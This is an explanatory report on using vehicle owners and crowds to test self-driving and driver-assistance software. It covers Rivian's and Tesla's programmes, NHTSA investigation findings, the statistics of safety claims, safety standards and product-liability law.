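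Press accounts disagree about two details. Anderson writes that testers share camera data but not footage. Castillo, who reviewed the agreement, lists interior and exterior footage among the data that Rivian may keep for up to five years after a tester leaves, and the agreement is the better evidence. Anderson also repeats a description of Point to Point as "eyes-off", but Stumpf, in *Rivian Is Inviting Owners To Beta Test Its New Point-To-Point Assisted Driving*, calls it "eyes-on". "Eyes-on" must be right for this test, because Rivian expects the driver to supervise throughout.

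Rivian began emailing invitations to its Autonomy Early Access Program on 16 November 2026. A confidentiality rule barred testers from posting about the feature they were testing, although they could still report safety problems to NHTSA. Rivian dropped the rule three days later, as Castillo (2026) reports in *Rivian Drops NDA From Autonomy Early Access Program*. Outsiders will therefore be able to see some failures that would otherwise have stayed private. The first versions were due to reach owners in December, so there are no results yet.

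Strict selection of testers should protect bystanders, but it makes the results harder to apply to later customers. Good results with drivers who have spotless records and know Rivian's software are weak evidence of how Point to Point will perform with a new buyer who lacks both advantages. Rivian told owners it would balance testers by region, model and other factors "so the participant group reflects the broader owner community", but excluding everyone who has caused an accident conflicts with that aim.

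Screening drivers can also exclude useful testers. Rivian counts forward collision warnings, but these can sound when another driver cuts in, as Castillo (2026) points out in *Rivian Autonomy Early Access Picks Weigh Collision Warnings*. People who drive in dense, aggressive traffic may get more warnings than equally careful people on quiet roads, yet they are most likely to encounter the cut-ins that engineers want to study. Testing in two warm states will also reveal little about how the software handles snow.

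### What US regulators have found

NHTSA has published findings from three investigations relevant to how owners supervise driving software. The first concerned Autopilot, which relied on the same kind of supervision as the FSD test programme but was separate from it.

| Subject of the investigation | Software | Crashes | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver attention (closed April 2024) | Autopilot | 467 | 54 | 14 |
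| Poor visibility (figures from March 2026) | FSD | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Traffic violations (figures from October 2025) | FSD | 14 | 23 | 0 |

Readers can't use these rows to rank the systems, because the investigations covered different periods and different kinds of crash. The rows also omit the miles driven, which are needed to calculate an accident rate.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) examined 956 crashes and excluded 489, for example because there was too little data or another driver was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In another 145, the car left a slippery road, and in 111 it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention were too weak for a system that did so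 much of the driving, and that this mismatch led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

Tesla recalled all cars with Autopilot in December 2023 and changed their warnings through a software update. NHTSA then opened another inquiry into whether the update worked. The agency's crash figures show that drivers supervising the system sometimes failed to prevent a crash even when they had enough time to react. The figures can't show how often supervision fails, because nobody counted the drivers who noticed a problem and braked.

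The second investigation is about sun glare, dust and other conditions that reduce a camera's visibility. FSD is supposed to detect when its view has deteriorated and warn the driver. In the crashes reviewed for NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), it either gave no warning or gave one just before the impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA has moved the case to its next stage, and Electrek reports that the agency is examining six more incidents that may be related.

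NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) mainly covers running red lights and driving the wrong way. It draws on 58 reports, 44 of which were complaints to the regulator. Only three of those complaints involved a crash, so a system based on crash reports would have missed the other 41 incidents. By December 2025 the number of complaints had risen to 62, though news of the investigation may have prompted some of the new ones.

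Some of the cars had stopped at a red light and then set off again. Suppose a car pulls away at 2 m/s² and the nearest lane of crossing traffic is 5 m ahead. If the car can brake at 7 m/s², the driver has just under two seconds to start braking and still stop short of that lane. An attentive driver should manage this, but someone reading a message probably won't. In other incidents FSD appeared to move into an oncoming lane with little warning, and NHTSA is asking whether even an attentive driver could have prevented the result.

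In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars with FSD Beta, partly because the software could go straight on from a turn-only lane. The 2025 investigation includes new reports of the same behaviour. These may have a different cause in the much newer software, but they show that releasing a fix doesn't prove that a type of failure has gone away.

Newer crashes are harder to interpret. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes the death of an 82-year-old in New Jersey. Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on, but the public record didn't show whether it was FSD or Autopilot. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three more deadly crashes and questions how much the public can learn from heavily redacted federal records.

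Driver assistance can also be on during a crash without causing it. In Texas, a Tesla hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

### Owners and trained safety drivers

A safety driver's whole job is to watch the software. The developer can train them on a closed track, limit their hours, put a second person in the car to take notes, and remove them from the job if they look away. An owner may be driving home tired with children in the back, and their only training is usually the manual and the on-screen warnings.

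In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people do several tasks in a cockpit simulator while an automated system monitored the engines. After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at noticing the system's failures if its reliability had stayed constant than if it had varied. They monitored the system well when they had no other task. A Tesla owner who has watched Full Self-Driving (FSD) handle the same junction correctly 200 times is in a similar position to the people whose system had constant reliability, although commuting differs from the simulated cockpit tasks.

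As driving software improves, the owners testing it have fewer reasons to pay attention, so they may catch a smaller share of its remaining mistakes. In a hypothetical case where the software makes half as many mistakes but the share that drivers fail to catch rises from 5% to 15%, the number of uncaught mistakes goes up by half. A carmaker that reported only the drop in total mistakes would appear to have made its cars safer.

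In 2013, Google let employees commute in cars that drove themselves on motorways while the employees supervised. Cameras in the cars recorded people using their phones, putting on make-up and, in one case, sleeping. Google gave up on the feature and concentrated on cars that need no supervision.

Paid safety drivers can fail too. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber had earlier cut its crews from two people to one. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the driver's inattention but also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers. Employing safety drivers evidently doesn't guarantee that they pay attention, so it is more useful to compare how particular programmes train and monitor their drivers. Rivian's monthly checks are stricter than a free trial but far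 looser than having a second person in the car.

Safety drivers and owners also differ in how they report problems. A safety driver can describe every takeover at the end of a shift, and an engineer can ask questions the same day. Owners take over for many reasons, such as impatience or spotting a parking space, and often nobody asks them why. Rivian plans to prompt its testers for feedback during drives, which should work better than its monthly survey because few people will remember three weeks later how far away another car was.

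### Variety, rare events and quick repairs

Owners take the software to many more places than a test team can. If 2.9 million cars each used FSD for ten minutes a day, they would accumulate 10 million hours in about three weeks, which would take a single test car over 1,100 years. Such a fleet should therefore encounter very rare events fairly often, though a new software version may be released before the three weeks are up.

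The public evidence for this advantage is weaker than the numbers make it seem. Red lights, turn-only lanes, low sun and railway crossings are familiar conditions that any conventional test campaign should include. *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that six Tesla drivers told NBC News they had experienced problems with FSD at railway crossings. Owners have mostly shown that the software can fail at familiar tasks, sometimes in particular places. Several of the red-light incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and a test team that never drove there could easily have passed the same software. Tesla may have found many stranger faults through its customers, but nobody else can judge them unless it publishes them.

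Quick repair is easier to document. In October 2021 a new version of FSD Beta caused false collision warnings and sudden braking. Tesla withdrew it within about a day and later recalled 11,704 cars. Fixing a faulty brake pipe in that many cars would have taken thousands of garage visits. NHTSA also understands that Tesla has dealt with the problem at the Joppa junction.

Tesla's response was slower in the case behind the poor-visibility investigation. It reported a fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began work on a better warning system the next day, seven months after the crash. In March 2026 NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. Over-the-air updates shorten only the last step of a repair, after somebody has noticed the failure, worked out its cause and decided that it is worth fixing.

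### The people outside the car

Bystanders bear part of the risk without having accepted it. The November 2023 crash killed a pedestrian. A pedestrian can't read the warnings, decline the software or switch it off in heavy rain, as an FSD customer can, and has no say in when a new version arrives.

Nobody asks pedestrians to consent to conventional road tests, so lack of consent alone doesn't set owner testing apart. The public isn't asked about sharing the road with learner drivers either. However, many countries require learners to display a sign and drive with a qualified person beside them, and the state decides when they may drive alone. A carmaker could accept similar limits by marking its test cars, keeping new versions away from schools at first and letting an outside body decide when to expand the testing. It could also start with trained staff and give customers a version only after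 it had passed tests on the same kinds of road.

The carmaker also controls most of the evidence about whether bystanders are safe. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Videos from owners are a useful check, but owners choose which drives to post, and a video of a near miss or a flawless drive across a city doesn't show how often such drives occur.

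### Evidence that could settle the argument

NHTSA's December 2025 request to Tesla is a good model for what carmakers could publish. The agency asked for the miles driven each month with FSD on and off, all complaints and crashes related to the alleged violations, and how long before each violation the driver received a warning. For every crash, it also asked for a timeline starting at least 30 seconds before the first violation and Tesla's assessment of whether an attentive driver could have intervened.

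These data would help measure the harm, but not how much owners add to conventional testing. To show what owners add, a carmaker would have to list the confirmed faults that owners found first, say whether its own tests had covered those situations, and give the dates when it learned of and repaired each fault. It should also count takeovers that prevented harm. When a driver brakes, nobody sees what the software would have done next, so engineers would have to replay a random sample of takeovers in a simulator and estimate how many would have ended in a crash if the driver had not intervened.

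The most direct comparison would be to give the same software version to owners and to trained safety drivers on similar roads, then count new faults, missed interventions and injuries in each group. Rivian could run a cheaper study using its waiting list. If suitable applicants outnumber places, it could invite some at random and compare all their driving with that of the applicants still waiting. A few hundred cars would produce too few crashes for a firm answer, but the data might show whether people with the new software brake late or come dangerously close to other road users more often.

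## What can crowd findings prove in a safety case?

A crowd can refute a claim of safety much more easily than it can establish one. Suppose a developer claims that its car never hits a wheelchair user when it has room to stop. If a player in an accurate simulator makes the car do so once, and engineers can reproduce the crash, the claim is false even if the player was trying to cause a crash.

If an autonomous car passes 10,000 tests that outsiders devised, the developer learns that it can handle those 10,000 situations, but not how often it will crash on real roads. If the system is a black box, the results may not even apply to a new situation.

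One failure doesn't necessarily refute a claim about a rate, though. A car that hits every loose wheel it meets might still cause fewer than one death per 100 million miles, because loose wheels are so rare.

### How many miles it takes to show a low death rate

The usual calculation assumes that trials are independent and representative of real use, and that the system stays the same throughout. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

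(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit is therefore about 1%.

For road deaths, each mile can count as a trial. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives a US rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, and the National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates* give 1.12 for the first half of 2026. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' fatality rate is no higher than the 2025 rate, a developer needs about 272 million miles without a death. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated 275 million miles from the 2013 rate of 1.09, which would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph about 12.5 years.

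Showing that the cars are twice as safe as human drivers would take twice as many miles. If one death occurs during testing, the developer needs about 431 million miles instead of 272 million to support the original claim. Kalra and Paddock estimated that measuring a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles can be enough to show a low injury rate.

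A large crowd of owners could drive 272 million miles quickly, but while they supervise the software, the results measure the car and driver together. Software updates also change the system being tested. Salako and Muhammad (2026) say in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that their reliability calculations apply only between significant updates.

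They also examine what happens if an assessor doubts that trials are independent. In their cautious analysis, confidence rises at first as successes accumulate but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long run without failures might only mean that conditions stayed easy. For example, thousands of players could use a simulator's default sunny weather and never give the car a difficult test.

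### What the developer knew beforehand

The mileage calculation ignores everything else known about the car. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher objects that any developer would take precautions that give some confidence in a vehicle before it goes on the road. The researcher's group therefore asks how much failure-free driving adds to that earlier confidence. A crowd that searched hard and found nothing might justify some of the earlier confidence, but the amount would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how likely the crowd was to find a fault.

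One failure can lower confidence far more than one success raises it. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor, which allows or blocks manoeuvres that the driving software plans. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then a wrong one. If the assessor ignores the type of failure, roughly 10 billion more correct decisions restore 95% confidence. If the assessor distinguishes false alarms from missed dangers, it can take 10 trillion. If the earlier evidence about the monitor is weaker, no number of further correct decisions is enough.

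These calculations are deliberately pessimistic, but they show why a report that "the car did something dangerous" is incomplete. The project team should ask whether the car braked unnecessarily or failed to brake when it needed to.

### Counting crashes and miles

Researchers now know both how many crashes driverless taxis have had and how far they have driven, a combination that collections of public reports lack. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in the same areas and years. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers.

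Driverless-car companies have to report even minor contact, while many human drivers never report small crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the companies' crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They found that 22% of the crash involvements they examined met or might have met that standard.

| | Waymo without a driver | Human drivers |
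|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable or police-reported crashes | 64 | 900,509 |
| Miles | About 50 million | About 222 billion |
| Crashes per million miles | 1.3 | 4.1 |

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers', and its injury crash rate was 81% lower. The gap in overall crash rates varied by city: Waymo's advantage was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin its rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The researchers had only about 555,000 Waymo miles in Austin, according to Collision Repair Mag. Human drivers would have had about two crashes over that distance at the average rate in the table, so a single crash could greatly change the result.

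This is strong evidence about crashes on the streets where Waymo operated, but the comparison excluded motorways. Even with no deaths, it would take more than five times 50 million miles to show a death rate as low as the national one.

Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the calculation above. They imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers. But Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together, so this total can't be used in the formula for deaths. The national death rate is also a poor match, since it includes motorways and motorcyclists.

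### Why crowd scenarios need weighting

A crowd's scenarios are not a random sample of traffic, so the share that a car fails is not an accident rate. D-RISK asked for rare events, and Safety Pool Studio accepts events that people fear but have not experienced.

In an invented example, half of a crowd's reports describe a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van and half describe a loose wheel. On the road, cars encounter the pedestrian a thousand times as often. A developer tests two versions of its software on both situations:

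| | Pedestrian | Loose wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of crowd reports | 50% | 50% |
| Encounters per 100 million miles | 1,000 | 1 |
| Version A fails | 1% | 50% |
| Version B fails | 2% | 10% |

If both situations count equally, version A fails 25.5% of the time and version B only 6%. To estimate failures on the road, the developer must multiply each failure rate by the exposure and add the results:

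failures per mile = Σ (encounters per mile × chance of failure in each encounter)

Version A then has 10.5 failures per 100 million miles and version B has 20.1. If the failures are equally harmful, version B is about half as safe on the road, although it looked four times better on the crowd's scenarios.

The exposure figures have to come from another source, such as recorded traffic, because the number of reports mostly reflects what people found memorable. The parameter values within each scenario must also resemble real traffic. An algorithm that picks the most dangerous speeds and distances is good at finding faults, but the failure rate in the tests it generates will be too high for this formula. The sum also leaves out any situation that nobody listed.

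Waymo uses a related kind of weighting. Its taxis drive more in some parts of a city than in others, and some parts have more crashes, so the company adjusts the human crash rate to match where its taxis drive. It has the crash records and mileage for human drivers to do this, whereas a collection of near-miss stories has no mileage.

A scenario suggested by the crowd can support a narrow safety claim if the car's failure rate in it is weighted by how often the scenario occurs. Suppose the car passes all 300 simulations of a loose wheel on the road, with speeds and distances chosen at random from a realistic range. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on its failure rate in that situation is 1%. If a car meets a loose wheel once per 100 million miles, the limit is one such failure per 10 billion miles. Road testing alone would take about 30 billion miles to show this. However, the result depends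 on how realistic the simulator is and how accurately the developer has estimated the frequency of loose wheels. If they are ten times as common as estimated, the limit is ten times as high.

### Where crowd evidence fits into safety standards

Salako and Muhammad summarise the main standards for automated cars. The last two columns of the table below are inferences from what each standard covers, not rules about crowd testing.

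| Standard | Subject | What a crowd could add | What it can't replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems | Reports of malfunctions | Software safety requirements and planned tests |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from systems that work as designed but not well enough | Situations the engineers didn't list | The developer's own design and validation work |
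| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components in vehicles | Scenes that a neural network misreads | An argument that the component is safe enough |
| UL 4600 | Evidence for safety claims about autonomous products | Counterexamples to those claims | The safety case itself |

Crowd scenarios fit most naturally under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. For example, when low sun hides the lane lines from a camera, no part has broken, so a search for malfunctions could miss the danger. The standard also covers activities after a system enters service, which gives developers a reason to keep collecting reports from road users.

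Under ISO 26262, developers rate a hazardous event by its severity, exposure and how well people could control it. The rating determines how rigorous and independent the safety work must be. A count of crowd reports is a bad basis for the exposure rating, but watching people in a driving simulator could help developers rate controllability. If 40 out of 100 participants fail to correct a sudden steering error, engineers shouldn't assume that most drivers would correct it easily.

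ISO 26262 also requires developers to specify safety requirements for software and to verify its individual units and their integration. A crowdsourced test can't be included in the verification records until an engineer links it to a requirement and a software version. DO-178C, the equivalent guidance for aircraft software, relies on similar links between requirements and tests. A pilot's report of a wrong altitude reading could therefore lead to a new requirement, but it couldn't replace the tests of that requirement.

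*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) distinguishes specific regulatory requirements, which a pass/fail test can check, from general ones, such as avoiding reasonably foreseeable collisions. For a general requirement, the developer must present an argument with quantified evidence and show how well its scenarios cover the operational design domain. The paper proposes using statistics to decide which scenarios are reasonably foreseeable. A crowd can suggest scenarios for this analysis, but its reports alone can't show that a scenario is common enough to count as reasonably foreseeable.

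### Military guidance and UK approval plans

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems advises testers to combine several kinds of evidence in an *assurance case*, a broader form of safety case that can also cover security and reliability. It says no single test method is sufficient, partly because a system may face billions or trillions of combinations of conditions. The guidance is for military programmes and is not binding.

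The guidebook recommends that developers record "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false, and answer each one. A reproducible crowd finding could be a defeater. The guidebook also recommends experiments to discover unknown behaviour rather than confirm specifications. An open search by outsiders would suit that purpose well.

The guidebook advises continuing to test a system after the military accepts it, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the worst failures are very rare. It suggests monitoring systems in use, collecting feedback from users and employing red teams, which try to make a system fail. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, Bieber and colleagues, 2020) proposes introducing risky systems gradually, much as hospitals train junior doctors. The system first uses its least risky abilities under supervision and records what it would have done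 with the riskier ones.

The guidebook also describes growth curves, which track failures over time to predict when a system will be reliable enough. Crowd data could easily make these curves misleading. If 1,000 people send 50 reports in March and 200 people send ten in April, the average per person is the same, so the fall in reports isn't evidence that the system has become more reliable.

The University of Warwick, which runs the Safety Pool database, says UK regulators will use it for type approval of automated driving systems. Type approval means an authority approves a vehicle design before companies can sell it. The university doesn't give a date or explain how regulators will choose scenarios, and there seems to be no public evidence that scenarios from Studio users will be among them.

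### From a crowd report to a revised safety case

A project needs a procedure for turning a crowd report into a change to the safety case. Suppose someone reports that a self-driving car nearly hit a wheelchair user in the rain. The project could handle the report like this:

1. **Record the report.** Staff keep the person's own words, add the software version if they can find it, and note that the car missed a danger instead of reacting to a false one. They label any details they have to guess.
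2. **Reproduce the failure.** In the earlier wheelchair scenario, a car travelling at 40 km/h on a wet road hits the wheelchair at about 13 km/h if it takes a second to start braking. With a delay of half a second, it would stop about 4 m short. The crash was therefore avoidable, and the slow reaction is a fault worth fixing.
3. **Create a hazard record.** Engineers describe the hazard as "late braking for a wheelchair user on a wet road" and rate its severity, exposure and controllability. They give a source for each rating. If they have no exposure data, they write "unknown", not "rare".
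4. **Challenge the safety case.** They link the record to every claim it contradicts and treat those claims as unsupported until they have resolved the problem. If the car is already in use, the developer decides immediately whether to restrict it. At 30 km/h it would stop about 8 m short even with the one-second delay, so a lower speed in the rain might be a good temporary measure.
5. **Add a regression test.** A regression test checks that a software change hasn't broken something that worked before. After the repair, engineers run the original case and random variations of it on every new version. They keep some variations hidden from the people who tune the software.
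6. **Revise the argument.** Engineers find out why the conventional campaign missed the fault. If it tested braking for people only on dry roads, they also need to repeat the tests with pedestrians and cyclists on wet ones. They then add the new results to the safety case and narrow any claim that the evidence no longer supports. Someone who didn't write the original argument checks the revision before the developer lifts the speed restriction.

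## Who is liable when crowdsourced testing causes harm or misses a fault?

No statute or published judgment seems to deal specifically with harm from crowdsourced testing. Courts would have to apply ordinary product liability, negligence and contract law. That law is mostly based on the assumption that a company tests a product and then sells it to someone else, whereas an owner who tries out unfinished driving software is both customer and tester.

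The likely defendants and the main legal question depend on what went wrong:

| What happens | Possible defendants | Main question for a court |
|---|---|---|
| A tester is hurt | Manufacturer, project organiser, employer | Was the product defective, or was someone careless? |
| A tester hurts a bystander | Tester, manufacturer, insurer | Who pays which part of the loss? |
| A manufacturer ignores a report, and the fault later causes harm | Manufacturer | What did it know, and how should it have responded? |
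| The crowd misses a fault | Manufacturer, occasionally the organiser | Could anyone have discovered the fault? |

### The laws that apply

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive lists software as a product, and *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) says this puts an app seller in the same position as a kettle maker. Free open-source software is exempt if its developers work outside any commercial activity.

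The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still governs earlier ones. It's less clear which rules apply when a car sold in 2025 downloads new driving software in 2027. That may depend on whether the update is a "substantial modification", meaning roughly a change to what the car does that the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee and that makes the car more dangerous.

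People generally can't use a directive against a private company until their country has turned it into national law. Hungary had done so by December 2025, Lithuania by June 2026 and Croatia by July, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany's Bundestag passed its version in October, according to the governing coalition's *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government hadn't yet sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, and in August Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Someone injured in a country without the new law would probably have to rely on the older national rules, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

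Northern Ireland also has to adopt the directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. The rest of the UK keeps the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which follows the 1985 directive and doesn't make clear whether downloaded software is a product. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a system for authorising self-driving cars, which makes a named company responsible for how each car drives. As of June 2025, the government planned to have the whole Act in operation in the second half of 2027.

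In the US, product liability is mainly state law. An injured person can argue that the particular item was made with a fault, that the design was unsafe or that the warnings were inadequate. Many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, but it binds them only where they have adopted it.

### A tester is hurt

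Suppose an owner is testing new driving software when the car swerves into a barrier and the owner breaks an arm. Under the EU directive, the owner has to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them. A court will presume the defect if an obvious malfunction caused the injury during ordinary use, though the manufacturer can rebut this presumption. Swerving on a clear road for no apparent reason might count as an obvious malfunction.

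The manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. This defence could work for a prototype that never leaves the company's own track. It's much weaker for software sent to customers' cars, because the directive counts a product as placed on the market if it is supplied for use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The law is unsettled for cases in between, such as inviting 20 members of the public to try a prototype on a closed road.

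The legal effect of labelling software "beta" is also unsettled. Courts consider how the manufacturer presented the product, so a clear warning that the software may steer badly could lower the level of safety a tester is entitled to expect. A court may also reduce or refuse compensation because of the tester's own conduct, such as reading a message when the car swerved.

The organiser of a project could be liable for negligence even if it made no product. For instance, a contest that paid for the most dramatic dashcam clips might encourage people to drive dangerously. A claimant would have to show that the organiser should have foreseen this and didn't take reasonable precautions. Such claims are most likely to arise from field tests, because filling in a form about a near miss carries almost no physical risk.

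An injured tester may have further rights as an employee, such as sick pay or accident insurance. The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831), which member states had to implement by 2 December 2026, makes it easier for some people to prove they are employees. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes employment and the platform has to disprove it. The directive covers paid work a platform organises with the help of automated monitoring or decision-making.

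A paid app tester whose tasks and ratings come from an algorithm might therefore benefit from the presumption, but volunteers who tell stories to a project like D-RISK would not. A scheme like Rivian's exercises some control, because owners have to use the software every week, but it doesn't pay them. Even for paid testers, the presumption doesn't automatically apply in social security cases, where an injured person may need it most.

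### A tester hurts a bystander

The closest precedent is *Benavides v. Tesla*, although the driver was an Autopilot customer, not a recruited tester. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while reaching for a dropped phone (Insurance Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

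Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* lists three alleged defects in the design:

- If Autopilot shut off because the driver's hands had been off the wheel too long, the driver could restart it immediately by shifting into park and back into drive.
- Tesla had designed Autopilot for divided highways with limited access, but drivers could switch it on wherever the road had lane markings.
- Autopilot neither warned McGee nor braked when it detected obstacles, including a pedestrian.

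The second point concerns the operational design domain, a recurring theme in deaths involving Autopilot since 2016, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. In June 2025, the judge let the claims about design and warnings go to a jury. According to the law firm WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, she dismissed the claims that this particular car had a manufacturing fault and that Tesla had carelessly misled the victims, to whom it owed no direct duty.

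In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on the driver, McGee, and 33% on Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation came to more than $42m, and the jury added $200m in punitive damages (Marquette Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). Punitive damages punish a defendant instead of making up for a loss, so McGee's share of the responsibility did not reduce them.

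Tesla asked for a different outcome or a new trial, arguing that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that Tesla had no duty to warn. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla also says a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. If that means three times Tesla's own share of the compensation, the total would fall from about $243m to about $170m.

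The case then went to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, where the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief on 9 July urging the judges to reverse the verdict. One jury's percentages don't reliably predict what others will decide, but the case shows that a jury can find a manufacturer liable even when the driver was obviously careless. It was also the first of these Autopilot trials with a third-party victim, and jurors may well have more sympathy for a bystander than for a driver who ignored the warnings.

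Under the EU directive, a third party's conduct doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. Suppose a bystander loses €3m and the court finds the driver 67% responsible and the defect 33%. In Florida, which generally divides compensation by fault, the manufacturer would owe about €1m. In the EU, the bystander can claim the full €3m from the manufacturer. The manufacturer can then try to recover part of this from the driver under national law, but few drivers have €2m. A carmaker that relies on owners to catch its software's mistakes therefore bears more of the cost of their inattention in the EU than in Florida.

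In Great Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay the victim when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then claim from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way an authorised car drives itself. Neither rule covers an owner who is supervising unfinished software, because that person is still the driver.

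Drivers can also face criminal charges, which no contract can transfer to the manufacturer. Gless, Di and Silverman (2022) describe two American cases in *Ca(r)veat Emptor*. Prosecutors charged the safety driver in Uber's 2018 crash with negligent homicide, and charged a Tesla driver with vehicular manslaughter after a 2019 crash in California killed two people. Gless and colleagues ask why prosecutors charged no manufacturer in either case, since the published facts suggest that the technology may have malfunctioned. Uber's safety driver pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023.

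### A manufacturer ignores a report

Suppose a cyclist reports that a self-driving car didn't slow down for a wheelchair user in the rain. Staff close the report as a duplicate, and six months later a car with the same fault kills someone. In a US negligence case, the family would have to show that the manufacturer knew or should have known of the danger and didn't respond reasonably. The cyclist's dated report is evidence that the manufacturer had notice of the danger.

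A formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) gives a rough idea of what counts as a reasonable response. A company is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could expect to prevent:

cost of precaution < probability of harm × size of harm

Suppose a repair costs $2m, and engineers put the chance of a death over the next year at 5%. If they value a death at $13m, the expected harm is $0.65m, and leaving the software alone might be defensible. If three more independent reports raise their estimate to 20%, the expected harm becomes $2.6m, and doing nothing has become careless. Juries rarely calculate like this, but the example shows why linking duplicate reports matters legally as well as technically. Four separate reports can together amount to legal notice of the fault, even if nobody connects them.

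Under the 1998 *Restatement*, a seller may also have a duty to warn people after the sale. The duty depends on whether the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, whether it can identify and reach the people in danger, whether those people are probably unaware of the risk, and whether the risk is great enough to justify the effort of warning them. A carmaker that can put a message on every customer's screen will have trouble arguing that it couldn't reach them. State courts differ on how far this duty goes.

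Federal law also requires a carmaker to notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a defect affects safety, and a federal court held in *United States v. General Motors* (1983) that a company can't avoid the duty by declining to reach a conclusion. Large carmakers must regularly send NHTSA totals of complaints about many vehicle systems, and reports from people who aren't customers count as complaints.

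A claimant in the EU doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer knew about the defect, but crowd reports can still be decisive evidence. Once the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The manufacturer also can't escape liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was a missing safety update that it could have supplied. Reed Smith advises companies to find out now where their testing and post-sale records are and how quickly they could explain them to a court. A project that deletes rejected reports could lose the evidence that it rejected them for good reasons.

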